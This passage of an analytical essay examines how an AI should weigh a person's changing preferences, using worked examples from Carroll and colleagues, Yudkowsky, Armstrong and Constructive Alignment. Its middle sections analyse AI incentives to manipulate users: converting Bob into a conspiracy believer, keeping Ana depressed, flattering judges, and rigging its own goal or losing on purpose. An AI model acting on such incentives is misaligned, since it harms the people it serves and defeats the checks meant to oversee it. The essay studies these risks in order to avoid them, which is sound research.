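Yudkowsky calls this kind of unpredictability "spread". It differs from "muddle", which is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't. He notes that even versions of Fred separated only by chance events would write different programs if each spent years learning to build an AI.

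Suppose the model gives Ana a 60% chance of caring most about her family at 75, a 30% chance of returning to the reserve, and a 10% chance of caring about neither. Buying the house scores 10 if she cares most about her family and 0 otherwise, so its expected score is 6. Funding the reserve scores 10 only if she returns to it, so its expected score is 3.

Waiting might seem better. Prices will rise, so suppose the right purchase at 75 scores only 7. By then the AI will know which one she wants, so waiting would score 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, slightly better than buying the house now. Yudkowsky similarly recommends that when humanity's future depends on decisions we have not yet made, the AI should leave the options open and wait for us to make them.

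Waiting doesn't work the same way on the no-AI path, because nobody is living it. When the real Ana reaches 75, she will have spent thirteen years with the AI, and her wishes may not show what she would have wanted without it. The AI may still face odds of 60, 30 and 10, in which case it will buy the house anyway, at the higher price, for an expected score of 0.6 × 7, or 4.2. Waiting helps only if the outcome depends on events the AI hasn't affected, such as whether Ana's niece has children.

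Yudkowsky's other safeguard is easier to carry over. He wants distant and uncertain future selves to have a strong say in stopping things and a weak say in starting them. An 80% chance that our remote future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason not to destroy the cheesecakes we have. The forecast of Ana at 75 would count more as a reason not to spend all her savings than as a reason to buy a particular house. If the forecast becomes too chaotic, Yudkowsky wants the AI to call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

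### If she would have died

On some branches, Ana dies before 75. If the AI persuades the real Ana to have a scan that finds a tumour in time, then without the AI she might have died at 70. The real Ana has years ahead of her that the modelled Ana on such a branch never reaches, and those are the years in which the AI has done her the most good.

Ignoring the branches where Ana dies would change the designer's forecast. Suppose that in 60 of 100 possible lives Ana recovers from her depression, and in 3 of those she dies before 75. In the other 40 she stays ill, and in 12 of those she dies before 75. She has recovered in 57 of the 85 lives that remain, which is 67% instead of 60%. The AI would then be using a healthier and luckier Ana than the one it started with. For someone with a usually fatal disease, the few surviving versions could be very unusual people.

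Another option is to use the last modelled Ana before each death. But the last months of life are often a bad time to ask people what they want. They may be in pain, confused or heavily medicated, and their wishes for the next week may have little to do with what they would want for the next ten years. The designer would have to go back to an earlier, healthier point in a life that never happened, and would face all the same difficulties in choosing that point, with less evidence.

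Dementia makes this worse, because the model keeps producing answers. If Ana would have developed Alzheimer's disease at 72, the forecast for 75 describes a woman who may want only quiet and familiar food. The AI could use that forecast to plan for her care if the real Ana is also likely to fall ill, but it would be a very poor reason to treat the rest of her wishes as settled, especially if the AI can prevent or delay the disease.

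### When to stop

So far the forecast has ended when Ana is 75, but nothing about that age is special. At 70 she might be grieving for her brother and want to be left alone. At 85 her family might have moved away, and she might wish she had stayed among her friends. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* remarks that Christiano's scheme replaces the question of what is right with the question of how long to run the simulation. People have thought about the first question for thousands of years but have hardly any intuitions about the second.

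The designer can avoid choosing a single date by keeping the modelled Ana the same age as the real one, so that her modelled values at 63 are used for decisions made when she is 63. This suits decisions with short-lived effects, such as what to have for dinner. Selling the land or buying the house affects every later year, so the designer still has to decide how far ahead to look.

Yudkowsky proposes a different kind of limit, based on the "distance" of an extrapolation, which is how hard it would be to explain to the present person. At a short distance, the person would readily agree once it was explained. At a medium distance, it would seem obvious only after long education and argument, and at a long distance, they would find it incomprehensible. He thinks that people acting for a friend should go no further than the short distance, because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond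 of interfering in others' lives "for their own good". If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, he thinks they should accept the friend's decision.

An AI might predict better than a friend and be less inclined to meddle, so it might safely go further. A reviewer can also test the measure by explaining the conclusion to the person and seeing what they say. But the result depends on when the person hears the explanation, so the same forecast can be close to them at one age and far from them at another. At 58, Ana might easily accept that she will one day want to live near her family, but at 62 she might not believe that she will ever want anything.

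### A life that no longer fits

Each year after activation, the no-AI path has less to do with the real Ana's circumstances. Suppose the AI helps her recover, and at 67 she marries a man she met at an evening class it had suggested. The modelled Ana has never met him, so when she wants a small house near her family at 75, she doesn't consider whether he could be happy there.

The AI could brief the modelled Ana on the real Ana's life, much as Franklin-Hall proposes to brief the earlier self of a patient with dementia. She would learn that in another life she has a husband called Martin who hates small towns, but she would not love him. To give her that love, the AI would have to model her meeting and marrying him, events from the life with the AI that the method was supposed to exclude.

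*Alignment as uploading with more steps* describes a related problem with copying a mind. A copy made once would tend to drift from the original person, and would have to keep studying her even to understand what she wants. Continued study is a remedy for an ordinary copy, but a model of the no-AI path can't use it freely, because everything it learned from Ana after activation might carry the AI's influence.

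If the AI only manages one woman's savings, the worlds with and without it might stay similar for years. A superintelligent AI could cure common diseases, end most paid work and change where people live. Ana's forecast wishes about pensions and hospitals would then be about things that no longer exist. The more such an AI changes the world, the sooner a forecast of life without it goes out of date. The designer then has to rely on the general values behind the wishes.

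### Do people know how much they will change?

Asking Ana what she expects to want later is unlikely to replace this modelling. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) presents evidence from more than 19,000 people that such answers would underestimate how much she will change.

In one study, 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 rated the importance of ten values, such as security and success. Some then rated the values as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to ten years later. The researchers compared, for example, the change that 30-year-olds predicted with the change that 40-year-olds remembered, since both cover the same decade of life. At every age, people predicted less change than those ten years older remembered. The gap narrowed with age but was still there among people over 50. A study of personality with 7,519 people had a similar result.

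In *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, the psychologist and writer Christian Jarrett (2013) objected that the researchers never followed anyone to see how much they really changed, so the mistake might lie in people's memories. Quoidbach and colleagues had tried to rule this out for personality, using 3,808 Americans who took a personality test in the mid-1990s and again about ten years later. They measured how closely two sets of scores agreed, with 1 meaning no change. Agreement was 0.52 for the Americans' real scores, 0.51 for the remembered scores in the new study, and 0.65 for the predicted scores. This suggests that people remember the amount of change fairly well but predict too little. However, the two groups took different tests, and the researchers did no such check for values.

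Jarrett's second objection matters more for forecasting. A person may expect to change without knowing in which direction, and the best guess is then no change. Suppose Ana rates security at 5 and is equally likely to rate it at 4, 5 or 6 in ten years. If she predicts 5, she will be off by two thirds of a point on average, and if she predicts 4 or 6, by a whole point. So she should answer 5, even though she will probably change. The researchers partly met this objection by asking another 1,163 people how much they had changed or would change "as a person". Again, people expected less change than others remembered.

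They also tried to show that the error costs people money. One group said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band play in ten years, while another group would pay only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago play in the coming week. Jarrett points out that the second group knew things the first could not, such as how the band's later albums had turned out.

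Later research has not settled how general the effect is. Another team compared the life satisfaction that Americans predicted with what they later reported, and Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020) then defended their position in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura found that Japanese and American adults differ in how strongly they show the effect.

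If the illusion is real even in part, it weakens the argument that an AI can safely serve people as they are today because they will leave room for their later selves. People who think they have finished changing will leave too little room. The illusion also gives the AI a reason to rely more on records of how people like Ana have changed and less on what she expects. But Jarrett's example of unknown direction also applies to the AI, which may know that Ana will change a good deal and still have no better single guess than Ana as she is.

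### Predicting one person

Language models can already imitate individuals over short periods. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered survey questions in each person's place. When the participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart, they matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time. The model matched the participants' answers about 69% of the time, or 85% as often.

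That percentage can mislead, because a model can match a person's answers more often than the person matches their own. Suppose Ana gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question 80% of the time. Her answers on two independent occasions will agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A model that always gave her usual answer would match her 80% of the time, so it would seem to predict her answers better than she does.

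In 2025, Olivier Toubia and colleagues asked more than 2,000 Americans about 500 questions each and used the answers to build "digital twins", language models that respond as a particular person would. On questions held back for testing, the twins were about 88% as accurate as people were at matching their own earlier answers. In a larger test the same year, Tianyi Peng and colleagues compared people's answers with their twins' across 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes, and found a correlation of only about 0.2 on average. Detailed information about a person helped the twins rank people relative to each other, but did little to improve predictions of anyone's exact answers. Models have advanced a great deal since then, and newer twins may well do better.

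Even a perfect score on such tests would be weak evidence that a model can project Ana forward to age 75. Hardly anyone loses their faith or moves across the country in two weeks, so a model can do well by assuming that people stay as they are. Over thirteen years, that assumption would leave out the very changes the forecast is meant to predict. Errors also build up. If each year brings a 5% chance that the model misses something that would change the course of Ana's life, the chance that it misses nothing of that kind in thirteen years is 0.95¹³, or about 51%.

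A better test would use old surveys that followed the same people for decades. Developers could give a model only what someone had said by 1995 and ask it to predict their answers in 2005. Its predictions would have to be more accurate than two simple baselines, one that assumes nobody changes and one that gives everybody the average change for their age. The developers would need to make sure the model had not learned the later answers, or facts about the person's later life, in training.

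Passing this test would be good evidence that the model can forecast lives that people went on to live. But nobody can check a forecast of how someone who lives with the AI would have lived without it. A company could compare its users with similar people who don't use the product, which might reveal a mistake in the average forecast but would not reveal one in Ana's.

### Experiences that nobody can value in advance

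The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that this kind of looking ahead fails for some choices, even when we know all the facts. In *Modal Prospection*, Paul, McCoy and Ullman suggest that people judge their possible futures with a "self simulator", a rough mental model of who they are. They compare it to the software that quickly approximates how objects fall and collide in computer games. People can use the simulator to learn about their own preferences as well as to predict what they will do.

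We usually decide between two futures by imagining what each would be like for us. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) describes cases where this fails. Some experiences, such as having a first child, are too unfamiliar for us to say how much we would value them. They may also change what we care about, so that our present preferences would be the wrong ones to judge them by. Paul's invented example is the chance to become a vampire. All your friends who have become vampires say that it is wonderful and that you can't understand until you try it, but they may say this only because becoming vampires changed what they value.

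Paul argues that the reports and satisfaction statistics of most people who have had the experience may not hold for you. Deciding by statistics alone, she says, means giving up your own point of view on one of the most personal choices you will make. She suggests asking yourself whether you want to discover who you would become.

Suppose that on the no-AI path Ana takes in her niece's young daughter at 68, and this is why she cares so much about her family at 75. At 62 she could read every study of older people who raise children and still not know what it would be like. So idealisation by adding facts and arguments might never produce the values she would have at 75. A forward model simulates Ana living through the experience and what she thinks afterwards, so it doesn't depend on what she can imagine at 62. This is probably the best argument for running the model at all.

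However, the real Ana may never take the child in, because the AI might find the niece some help so that nobody needs to. The AI would then be buying a house based on a love for its surroundings that the modeled Ana developed over years the real Ana never had. Before acting on a value that came from a particular experience, the AI should check whether the real Ana has had that experience or is likely to.

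### Judging a life from its end

*Constructive Alignment* has a way to look back from a later point without forecasting a life that doesn't happen. It judges a whole course of events from the preferences the person really has at the end. If θ_T stands for the person's preferences at a final time T, and τ for everything that happened up to then, the requirement is

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε.

D measures how dissatisfied the person is when they look back. It is high if they would have preferred some readily available change to the course of events. ε is the amount of dissatisfaction the designer will tolerate. The requirement, called reflective endorsement, rules out plans that please someone now but that they will regret later, and allows plans that are hard at first but that they will come to approve of.

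The result depends on the horizon, T. Suppose the AI moves Ana to her family's town at 66. At 67 she misses her friends and would reverse the move. At 75 she is glad she came. At 85 her family has left for work elsewhere, and she wishes she had never moved. A designer who sets T at 67 or 85 forbids the move, and one who sets it at 75 allows it. *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that the requirement is relative to the horizon, and mentions that the designer could ask for approval over a longer window, or add up the person's regrets at different times and give less weight to some. A window from 67 to 85 would show that Ana's opinion changes twice, but the designer would still have to decide whether that rules out the move.

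Looking back from one date also ignores how the earlier years felt at the time. If Ana is miserable from 66 to 72 but has forgiven everyone by 75, her six years of misery don't count, even though people often make peace with things they had good reason to hate.

By the final date Ana will also have lived with the AI for years, so the AI may have partly shaped her approval. *Constructive Alignment* therefore adds a separate limit on how far the AI may move her preferences from a baseline, such as how they would have developed with minimal intervention. The limit applies to the difference between her average preferences with the AI and her average preferences under the baseline. Suppose that without the AI, Ana would have been equally likely to end up devoted to the reserve or to her family. The baseline average is then halfway between the two. An AI that left her mildly interested in both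 would match that average exactly and stay within the limit, even though she would never have ended up that way without the AI.

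## What the AI gains from changing the person under each choice

A designer needs to limit the AI's influence on Ana only if the AI has something to gain from changing her. That depends mostly on which of her selves does the evaluating. Carroll and colleagues compared the options in a formal model, and none of those they tried completely removes the problem.

### A model in which the person can change

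Researchers usually describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of the situations the world can be in, the actions open to the AI, the chance that each action leads from one situation to another, and a reward function that scores every step. In their dynamic reward Markov decision process, Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with several, one for each state of mind θ the person could be in. The AI's actions can then change θ as well as the world.

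For Ana, a situation might be "savings in the bank, living alone" and an action might be "buy the house". Her reward function in a given state of mind is whatever the best available preference-learning method would output if developers applied it to her in that state. Her depression is therefore part of θ, whether or not we would call it a change of values.

In each state of mind, a person rates every possible step, including steps they would take in a different state. At 62, Ana has a view on whether she should get the house at 75, and at 75 she has a view on how she spent her money at 62. If one plan is rated best in every state, the AI can follow it. Otherwise the case is "normatively ambiguous", and the designer has to decide which state's ratings count.

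In the model, the AI already knows all these ratings and how its actions would change them, so the problems the model shows would remain even if an AI understood Ana perfectly.

### Five ways to keep score

Let R(θ, t) be the rating that the person in state θ gives to what happens at step t. The person's actual state at step t is θₜ, and the AI plans for H steps. Under each objective, the AI maximizes the expected value of a different sum over those steps.

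| Objective | Sum to maximize | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Σ R(θ₀, t) | Ana at activation |
| Natural shifts reward | Σ Σ P(θₜ = θ if the AI does nothing) × R(θ, t) | At each age, Ana as she would have been on the no-AI path |
| Privileged reward | Σ R(θ*, t) | One state θ* that the designer picks, such as Ana at 59 |
| Real-time reward | Σ R(θₜ, t) | At each age, Ana as she really is |
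| Final reward | Σ R(θ_H, t) | Ana as she is at the end, after years with the AI |

Some of these rewards match the choices in earlier sections only loosely. Initial reward fits the default well if step 0 is activation, but in practice step 0 may be the day developers collected Ana's preferences. Under the natural shifts reward, Ana at 62 rates the expense of buying the house, and the forecast Ana at 75 rates living in it. A designer who wants the forecast 75-year-old to judge both has to make her the privileged state. Carroll and colleagues also class Yudkowsky's idealised selves as privileged reward. The real Ana may never be able to return to an earlier, healthy state. Privileged reward can still use that state, although the model otherwise covers only states of mind that the person could reach.

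Real-time and final reward matter because some current systems resemble them. A recommender system that maximizes clicks over time resembles real-time reward, because the user judges each moment as it happens. Chatbots are usually trained by having people compare finished responses, which is closer to final reward because the judge has already read the response. A chatbot can then score well by flattering the judge or hiding information.

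### Bob's choices in full

Bob, the man whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist, rates exposure to the theories at −100 as a sceptic and +100 as a believer. The full example also needs his ratings for being left alone, which are 10 a step as a sceptic and −100 a step as a believer. Each exposure makes him a believer or keeps him one, and each step without exposure returns him to scepticism. If he starts as a sceptic and the AI plans for three steps, the totals are:

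| Objective | Leave him alone | Expose him at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | 30 | −300 |
| Natural shifts reward | 30 | −300 |
| Real-time reward | 30 | 100 |
| Final reward | 30 | 300 |

Under real-time reward, converting Bob still benefits the AI only from the third step. Under final reward, it benefits the AI immediately, because even with a single step the AI gets 100 instead of 10 by making sure that a believer does the judging.

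Initial reward looks safe only because Bob starts as a sceptic. If he starts as a believer, it leads to lock-in, since exposing him for three steps scores 300 and leaving him alone scores −300. Asking him about his preferences every so often may not help, because a believer may say he wants to remain one.

The natural shifts reward handles this case better. Without exposure, Bob would be a sceptic after one step, so the believer judges only the first step and the sceptic judges the rest. The AI's best plan is to expose him once more and then stop, for a total of 100 + 10 + 10 = 120. But if the AI replans at every step, each time forecasting from Bob as he is at that moment, every new plan starts with one more exposure and the AI never stops. Carroll and colleagues find the same behaviour in an AI that replans this way. A product that moves its anchor date with every update could make the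 same mistake.

### The same numbers with a different story

Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100. Once she is exercising, she has more energy and rates nudges at +100, even for times when she will be tired again. An AI maximizing real-time reward would nudge her, just as it would convert Bob.

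Many people would accept this for Diana but not for Bob. Others would call it paternalistic even for Diana, since she may have good reasons for wanting to be left in peace. But a formula that uses only the ratings must treat the two alike. Ana's case has the same structure if an AI persuades her to accept treatment that she doesn't want at first but is later grateful for. The designer needs other evidence to tell whether she is more like Diana or Bob, and the tests for a healthy starting point could supply some of it.

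Defending real-time reward on the grounds that the AI has done Bob a favour if he really is that happy assumes that 100 points mean the same to both Bobs. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which this assumption leads to an odd result. A person's original self rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. The influenced self rates being left alone at 25 and being influenced at 20. Both selves prefer being left alone by 5 points. Over three steps, leaving the person alone scores 15, while influencing them twice and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The AI therefore influences the person against the preference both selves share, because the influenced self rates everything 20 points higher.

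Letting the selves adjust their ratings doesn't help. If sceptical Bob learns that the believer's ratings will outweigh his, he can rate conversion at −1,000, the believer can then raise his own ratings, and so on without end.

### Would a shorter planning horizon help?

Under real-time reward, converting Bob benefits the AI only from the third step, so making the AI plan less far ahead could remove its incentive to convert him. But Carroll and colleagues prove that, in simple cases where the AI can change a person permanently, influence becomes part of the best plan once the horizon is long enough, provided the person's average rating after the change is higher than any plan could achieve without it. An AI that will manage Ana's affairs for decades has a long horizon, so it could gain from spending a difficult year teaching her to want less.

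But an AI with a short horizon still gains from other kinds of influence. A misleading headline gets a click now but makes the reader distrust the site later, and an AI that looks only one step ahead doesn't count the distrust. YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, although a longer horizon could also let a system learn how to addict people.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively plans. Suppose a recommender picks one video at a time, but its developers train it to predict how long the whole session will last and keep retraining it on the results. If its predictions are accurate enough, it will end up behaving like a system that plans the whole session.

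### The man who wanted to be a poet

Carroll and colleagues adapt another example from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but an AI assistant could motivate him. If he becomes a poet, he will hate the life.

Under initial reward, the AI makes Derek a poet and keeps him one, because that is what he wanted at the start. He then rates his own life at −10 a step, but his ratings don't affect the AI's score. The natural shifts reward gives the same result, because without the AI, Derek would have gone on dreaming about poetry without trying it and would never have found out what the life is like.

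Final reward leads to a stranger plan, in which the AI keeps Derek a poet until the last step and then lets him stop, presumably so that the man who looks back once again admires poets. Of these four, only real-time reward, which did badly with Bob, leaves Derek alone.

Clickbait works in a similar way. A reader who has seen little of it enjoys it more than ordinary news, but repeated exposure makes them disillusioned. If the AI did nothing, they would never become disillusioned, so both initial and natural shifts reward leave out the disillusioned reader's preferences and favour clickbait at every step.

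With a fixed date, the AI has no reason to make the judge easier to please. But it may still gain from changing the real person, because the outcomes the judge prefers may require that change or come with it.

### What each choice rewards in Ana's case

The real Ana can sign documents, refuse, spend her money or move house, so her wishes affect what happens even when someone else's ratings determine how good the outcome is.

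Suppose the AI starts from Ana at 59, who wants the reserve, but the purchase needs the signature of Ana at 62. The reserve scores 10 and no reserve scores 0. If the AI only explains the plan, there is a 20% chance that she signs, for an expected score of 2. If it spends six months trying to change her mind, the chance rises to 90% and the expected score to 9. The AI therefore gains 7 expected points from those six months, and the score is the same whether it changes her mind by getting her treated or by making her feel guilty.

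If the AI could buy the land without Ana's signature, it would score 10 whether or not she agreed, so it would gain nothing by persuading her. But it would then be spending her money over her objections. Requiring her signature protects her from this but also gives the AI a reason to influence her, so she needs some protection against pressure too.

The default can reward the AI for keeping Ana ill. Suppose that at 62 she rates a quiet year at 2 and a year spent running a reserve at −3. If the AI doesn't intervene, there is an even chance that her brother gets her to a doctor, after which she recovers and builds the reserve. The AI's expected score over ten years is then 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × (−30) = −5. If it talks her out of seeing the doctor, it scores 20. The AI therefore gains 25 points by actively causing the lock-in.

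The no-AI path avoids that reward if the forecast includes her recovery, since the recovered Ana would judge the later years. But it can reward steering the real Ana towards the forecast one. If the real Ana has married Martin, who hates small towns, she may refuse to move near her family at 75. The forecast Ana rates the move highly, so the AI gains by talking the real Ana into it, even if this damages her marriage.

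### Influence compared with what?

To say that an AI changed someone, we need to know how they would have developed without it. Carroll and colleagues call this the natural reward evolution, which is the probability of each possible sequence of states of mind θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on when the AI always does nothing. A plan influences the person if it changes these probabilities, and an objective creates an incentive for influence if every best plan under that objective influences the person.

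This definition is deliberately broad. Some earlier researchers said an AI has an incentive to change a person's values only when doing so is a means to a higher score. On that view, Ana's change of mind about the signature is a means, but Derek's misery is a side effect, because his dislike of poetry does not raise the AI's score. Carroll and colleagues count both, since the person changes either way. They would also count Ana's recovery if the AI helped cause it, so influence in their sense isn't always harmful.

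The definition also needs a clear meaning for "doing nothing", which many systems lack. A news feed, for example, has to show something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the inactive option because a site that ranked stories by readers' votes would probably show it, but they admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. The same problem arises for an AI that manages Ana's money. If it does nothing after taking over her accounts, her bills go unpaid, whereas her brother or a bank might have paid them if nobody had ever switched it on. Cutting at activation means using the second case, so the designer has to forecast what her brother or the bank would have done for the next thirteen years.

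Staying close to a baseline can be too restrictive, even when the baseline is clear. Carroll and colleagues try an objective that uses real-time reward but forbids any plan that changes the natural evolution. In most of their examples, the only plan left is to do nothing. An AI under this rule couldn't help Ana recover sooner.

They compare eight objectives, including a rule that every one of the person's selves must prefer the plan to inaction. Each objective either permits influence that most people would object to or is so cautious that the AI can do very little. The examples have only two or three states of mind, and they prove that these failures can happen, but not how often they would happen to real people or that all the objectives are equally bad. Final reward gives an AI far more reason to manipulate its user than the natural shifts reward does, because the user will judge the AI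 after being changed by it.

### Goals that the AI can't influence

Earlier work asked a narrower question, which is whether an AI can influence its own goal. It generally assumed that there was one correct goal to find. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, measure misalignment as

E[ |u̇ − ũ| ],

the expected gap between the designer's true utility u̇ and the AI's utility ũ, after putting both on the same scale. If we apply this to Ana, we have to choose which Ana supplies u̇. The same AI could have no misalignment with Ana at 62 and a great deal with Ana at 75.

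Two methods the pair developed later are what Armstrong and colleagues call uninfluenceable, meaning that the goal depends only on facts about the world. Armstrong and colleagues also define a weaker property: a way of learning goals is "unriggable" if the AI's actions can't change the goal it should expect to end up with, averaged over everything it might learn.

A game of chess illustrates the difference. A coin toss decides which colour the AI will play, and it is supposed to win. Before the toss, it can flip a switch so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins instead. Whether or not it flips the switch, there is a 50% chance that its goal will be a win for White, so the process is unriggable. But the AI flips the switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

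Natural reward evolution has a similar gap. Suppose that without the AI, chance would have left Ana devoted to the reserve in half her possible lives and to her family in the other half. If the AI steers her to the opposite concern in each of those lives, the proportions stay the same. The AI hasn't influenced her by this definition, even though it has changed what she cares about in every life.

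Armstrong and colleagues show that an AI that can rig its goal may even choose a plan that is worse by every goal it might have. Suppose a child's mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". A banker's career is worth 10 points, a doctor's is worth 1, and asking the mother loses 1 point whichever career is right. An AI in the child's place asks the mother, because her answer makes banking the goal, and scores 9. It gives up a point to choose its own goal, much as an AI under real-time reward might spend some of Ana's money on making her easier to satisfy.

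An uninfluenceable goal prevents this, but it can still be the wrong goal. In another version of the experiment, each parent is equally likely to say either career, independently of the other. The ordinary learner asks the father, who is nearer, and expects to score 5.2. Its true average is 2.45, because the mother's answer is the correct one. The AI with the counterfactual goal walks to the mother and scores 5.0. But the mother's answer is correct only because the researchers chose "walk to the mother" as the default policy. If they had chosen the father, his answer would have been correct. Similarly, the designer's description of Ana's life without the AI determines the AI's target, even though the AI can't alter that target.

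Under initial, natural shifts and privileged reward, the AI can't change the values used to judge outcomes. Unlike real-time and final reward, these three therefore meet this standard if the AI reasons correctly about them. Even if the AI can't influence its goal, it may still change the person, as when Derek becomes an unhappy poet under initial reward.

Removing the AI's incentive to influence people also conflicts with letting them correct it. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if humans can modify the learning process while it runs, the AI will almost certainly be able to rig it. If Ana at 64 can change the AI's goal by telling it that it has misunderstood her, the AI may gain by influencing what she tells it. If she can't, the designers have to get everything right beforehand, including what counts as Ana saying something.

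Carroll and colleagues also doubt that people's preferences are usually robust enough for the path-specific method of Farquhar, Carey and Everitt. They point out that preferences are not robust enough even in the recommender system that those three researchers simulated.

### A budget for influence

*Constructive Alignment* builds directly on the model with changing rewards but drops the aim of preventing influence. It lets the AI pursue its best estimate of the person's well-being, within its limit on how far preferences may move from a baseline. If Δ(t) is the distance from the baseline at step t, the limit has two parts:

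Σ Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ for every t.

B is a total budget. The formula caps how far preferences may be from the baseline at any one time, although the paper presents δ as a limit on how fast they may change. A slow change that goes too far therefore breaks the limit just as a sudden one does.

Adding up the distances has the awkward effect that helping a person early can use more of the budget than manipulating them later. Suppose the AI helps Ana recover at 63, and she would otherwise have stayed ill. If this puts her preferences 0.3 away from the baseline in each of the thirteen years from 63 to 75, it uses 3.9 of the budget. If the AI instead manipulates her by the same amount at 74, it uses 0.3 in each of two years, or 0.6 in total. A budget big enough for the recovery would be more than six times what the manipulation uses.

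The designer could reduce the penalty for Ana's recovery by changing the baseline. *Constructive Alignment* suggests that an AI teacher might be compared with a human tutor instead of with no teaching. If Ana's baseline included a good doctor, her recovery might carry almost no penalty. But the baseline would then describe the care she ought to have had, and someone would have to decide what else she ought to have had.

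The paper also requires that the AI not reduce, on average, the accuracy of the factual beliefs that shape the person's preferences. This would protect Bob if the theories are false. It would protect Ana less if the AI truthfully told her how many small reserves fail but left out the ones that succeed. As long as her beliefs didn't become less accurate overall, the AI could use the rest of its budget to move her towards the preferences that are easiest for it to satisfy.

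## When past commitments and present wishes conflict

Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better. She tells it to refuse any future requests she makes for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order her fast food. Carroll and colleagues use this example to ask whether the assistant should follow her original preference or respect the autonomy of the Alice who is asking now.

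According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a summary of the rules OpenAI published for its models in 2025, later instructions override earlier ones if they have the same level of authority and are equally explicit. Alice would therefore get her fast food. Anthropic asks its assistant Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, but also to give weight to their long-term flourishing, so the answer in Alice's case depends on Claude's judgement.

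Training an assistant to maximize Alice's future satisfaction could lead to a worse outcome than her eating one burger. In Carroll and colleagues' continuation of the story, the assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits does. She ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it, which would have horrified her when she gave the instruction.

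### The instruction on the no-AI path

A counterfactual model doesn't settle the matter, because on the no-AI path Alice has no assistant to instruct. She might have asked her sister to keep crisps out of the house, or made a resolution and broken it within a week. If the AI correctly forecasts that without it she would have bought a burger tonight, and acts on that forecast, it will order the burger. But Alice was asking for help she wouldn't have had on that path, so we can't tell from her behaviour there whether the AI should give it.

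The counterfactual model can help establish whether the wish behind Alice's instruction is her own. If she would have wanted to eat better anyway, the AI didn't talk her into it. The designer then has to give the instruction some authority as a decision, as a bank does with a standing order, instead of using it only as evidence about which meals she likes. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their formal model has no direct way to express this, because people in it can't explicitly rate a change from one state of mind to another.

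### Why she changed her mind

How much authority the instruction keeps depends on what has changed since Alice gave it.

| What changed | Example | Better claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New information | Her doctor finds that the diagnosis was wrong | Later wish | The fact is true and removes her reason for the instruction |
| Considered revision | She decides that eating out with friends matters more than a strict diet | Later wish | She can explain both views and gives the same answer on different days |
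| Slow drift | She gradually stops caring about her diet | Usually the later wish | She accepts the change when someone points it out |
| Temptation | She is hungry and walks past a burger bar | Earlier wish | She wants an exception tonight but wants the rule back tomorrow |
| Illness | She becomes manic and thinks nothing can harm her | Earlier wish, if the illness has impaired this judgement | The change began with other symptoms, and she has returned to her old view after past episodes |
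| Pressure from others | A friend keeps mocking her diet | Earlier wish, until she can decide freely | She says something different in private |

When Alice has revised her values after careful thought, favouring her later view may seem arbitrary. Parfit discusses the philosopher Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values spontaneity and risk but expects to value security and status in twenty years. Parfit thinks it would be irrational for him to give equal weight to values he now considers worthless. That gives the young man a reason to bind his older self, but it gives the older man just as good a reason to ignore the binding. Parfit also sees no general reason to assume that people become wiser with age or that their ideals decay. The better argument for following Alice's later wish is that the later Alice has to live with the result and can still explain, discuss and correct what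 she wants.

Drift is harder to judge because there may be no moment when the person decided anything. Keeping up an old commitment also doesn't prove that someone still believes in it. *Constructive Alignment* cites research on the sunk-cost effect, which makes people persist with failing projects because of what they have already invested. If Ana were still paying an architect to design her reserve, the AI should ask her why before treating the payments as a sign that she cares about it.

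Temptation has a more recognizable pattern. Parfit describes people who care less about the future the further away it is, with the steepest drop in the near future. Suppose Alice divides the value of anything by one plus the number of days until it arrives. Eating a burger is worth 5 to her at the time, and skipping it is worth 10 a week later, when she feels healthier. Ten days beforehand, the burger is worth 5/11, or 0.45, and skipping it is worth 10/18, or 0.56, so she plans to skip it. When the day comes, the burger is worth 5 and skipping it is worth 10/8, or 1.25, so she changes her mind even though she has learned nothing new. If she discounted the future at a constant daily rate, the ratio between the two values would stay the same, so she would not change her mind.

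The AI can check for this pattern by asking Alice about next month. If she wants fast food tonight but still wants the rule next month, she is probably giving in to temptation. If she wants to drop the rule next month too, she has probably changed her mind. The best time to ask her is after a meal, since hunger makes people more impatient.

Her original instruction is also evidence. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) explains that people who know they will be tempted value ways to bind themselves, such as not taking credit cards to a casino. People who are unsure about the future prefer to stay flexible, and those who don't recognize their own tendencies are unlikely to pay for either. So Alice's request suggests that she expected temptation, but if she hadn't made one, that wouldn't show she was safe from it.

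We might also compare the kinds of wishes in conflict. *Constructive Alignment* distinguishes short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that values can take priority over immediate requests. This priority favours the diet if Alice is alone and hungry. But if her father is visiting and they have always gone to the same burger bar together, her request may express something she values more than her diet.

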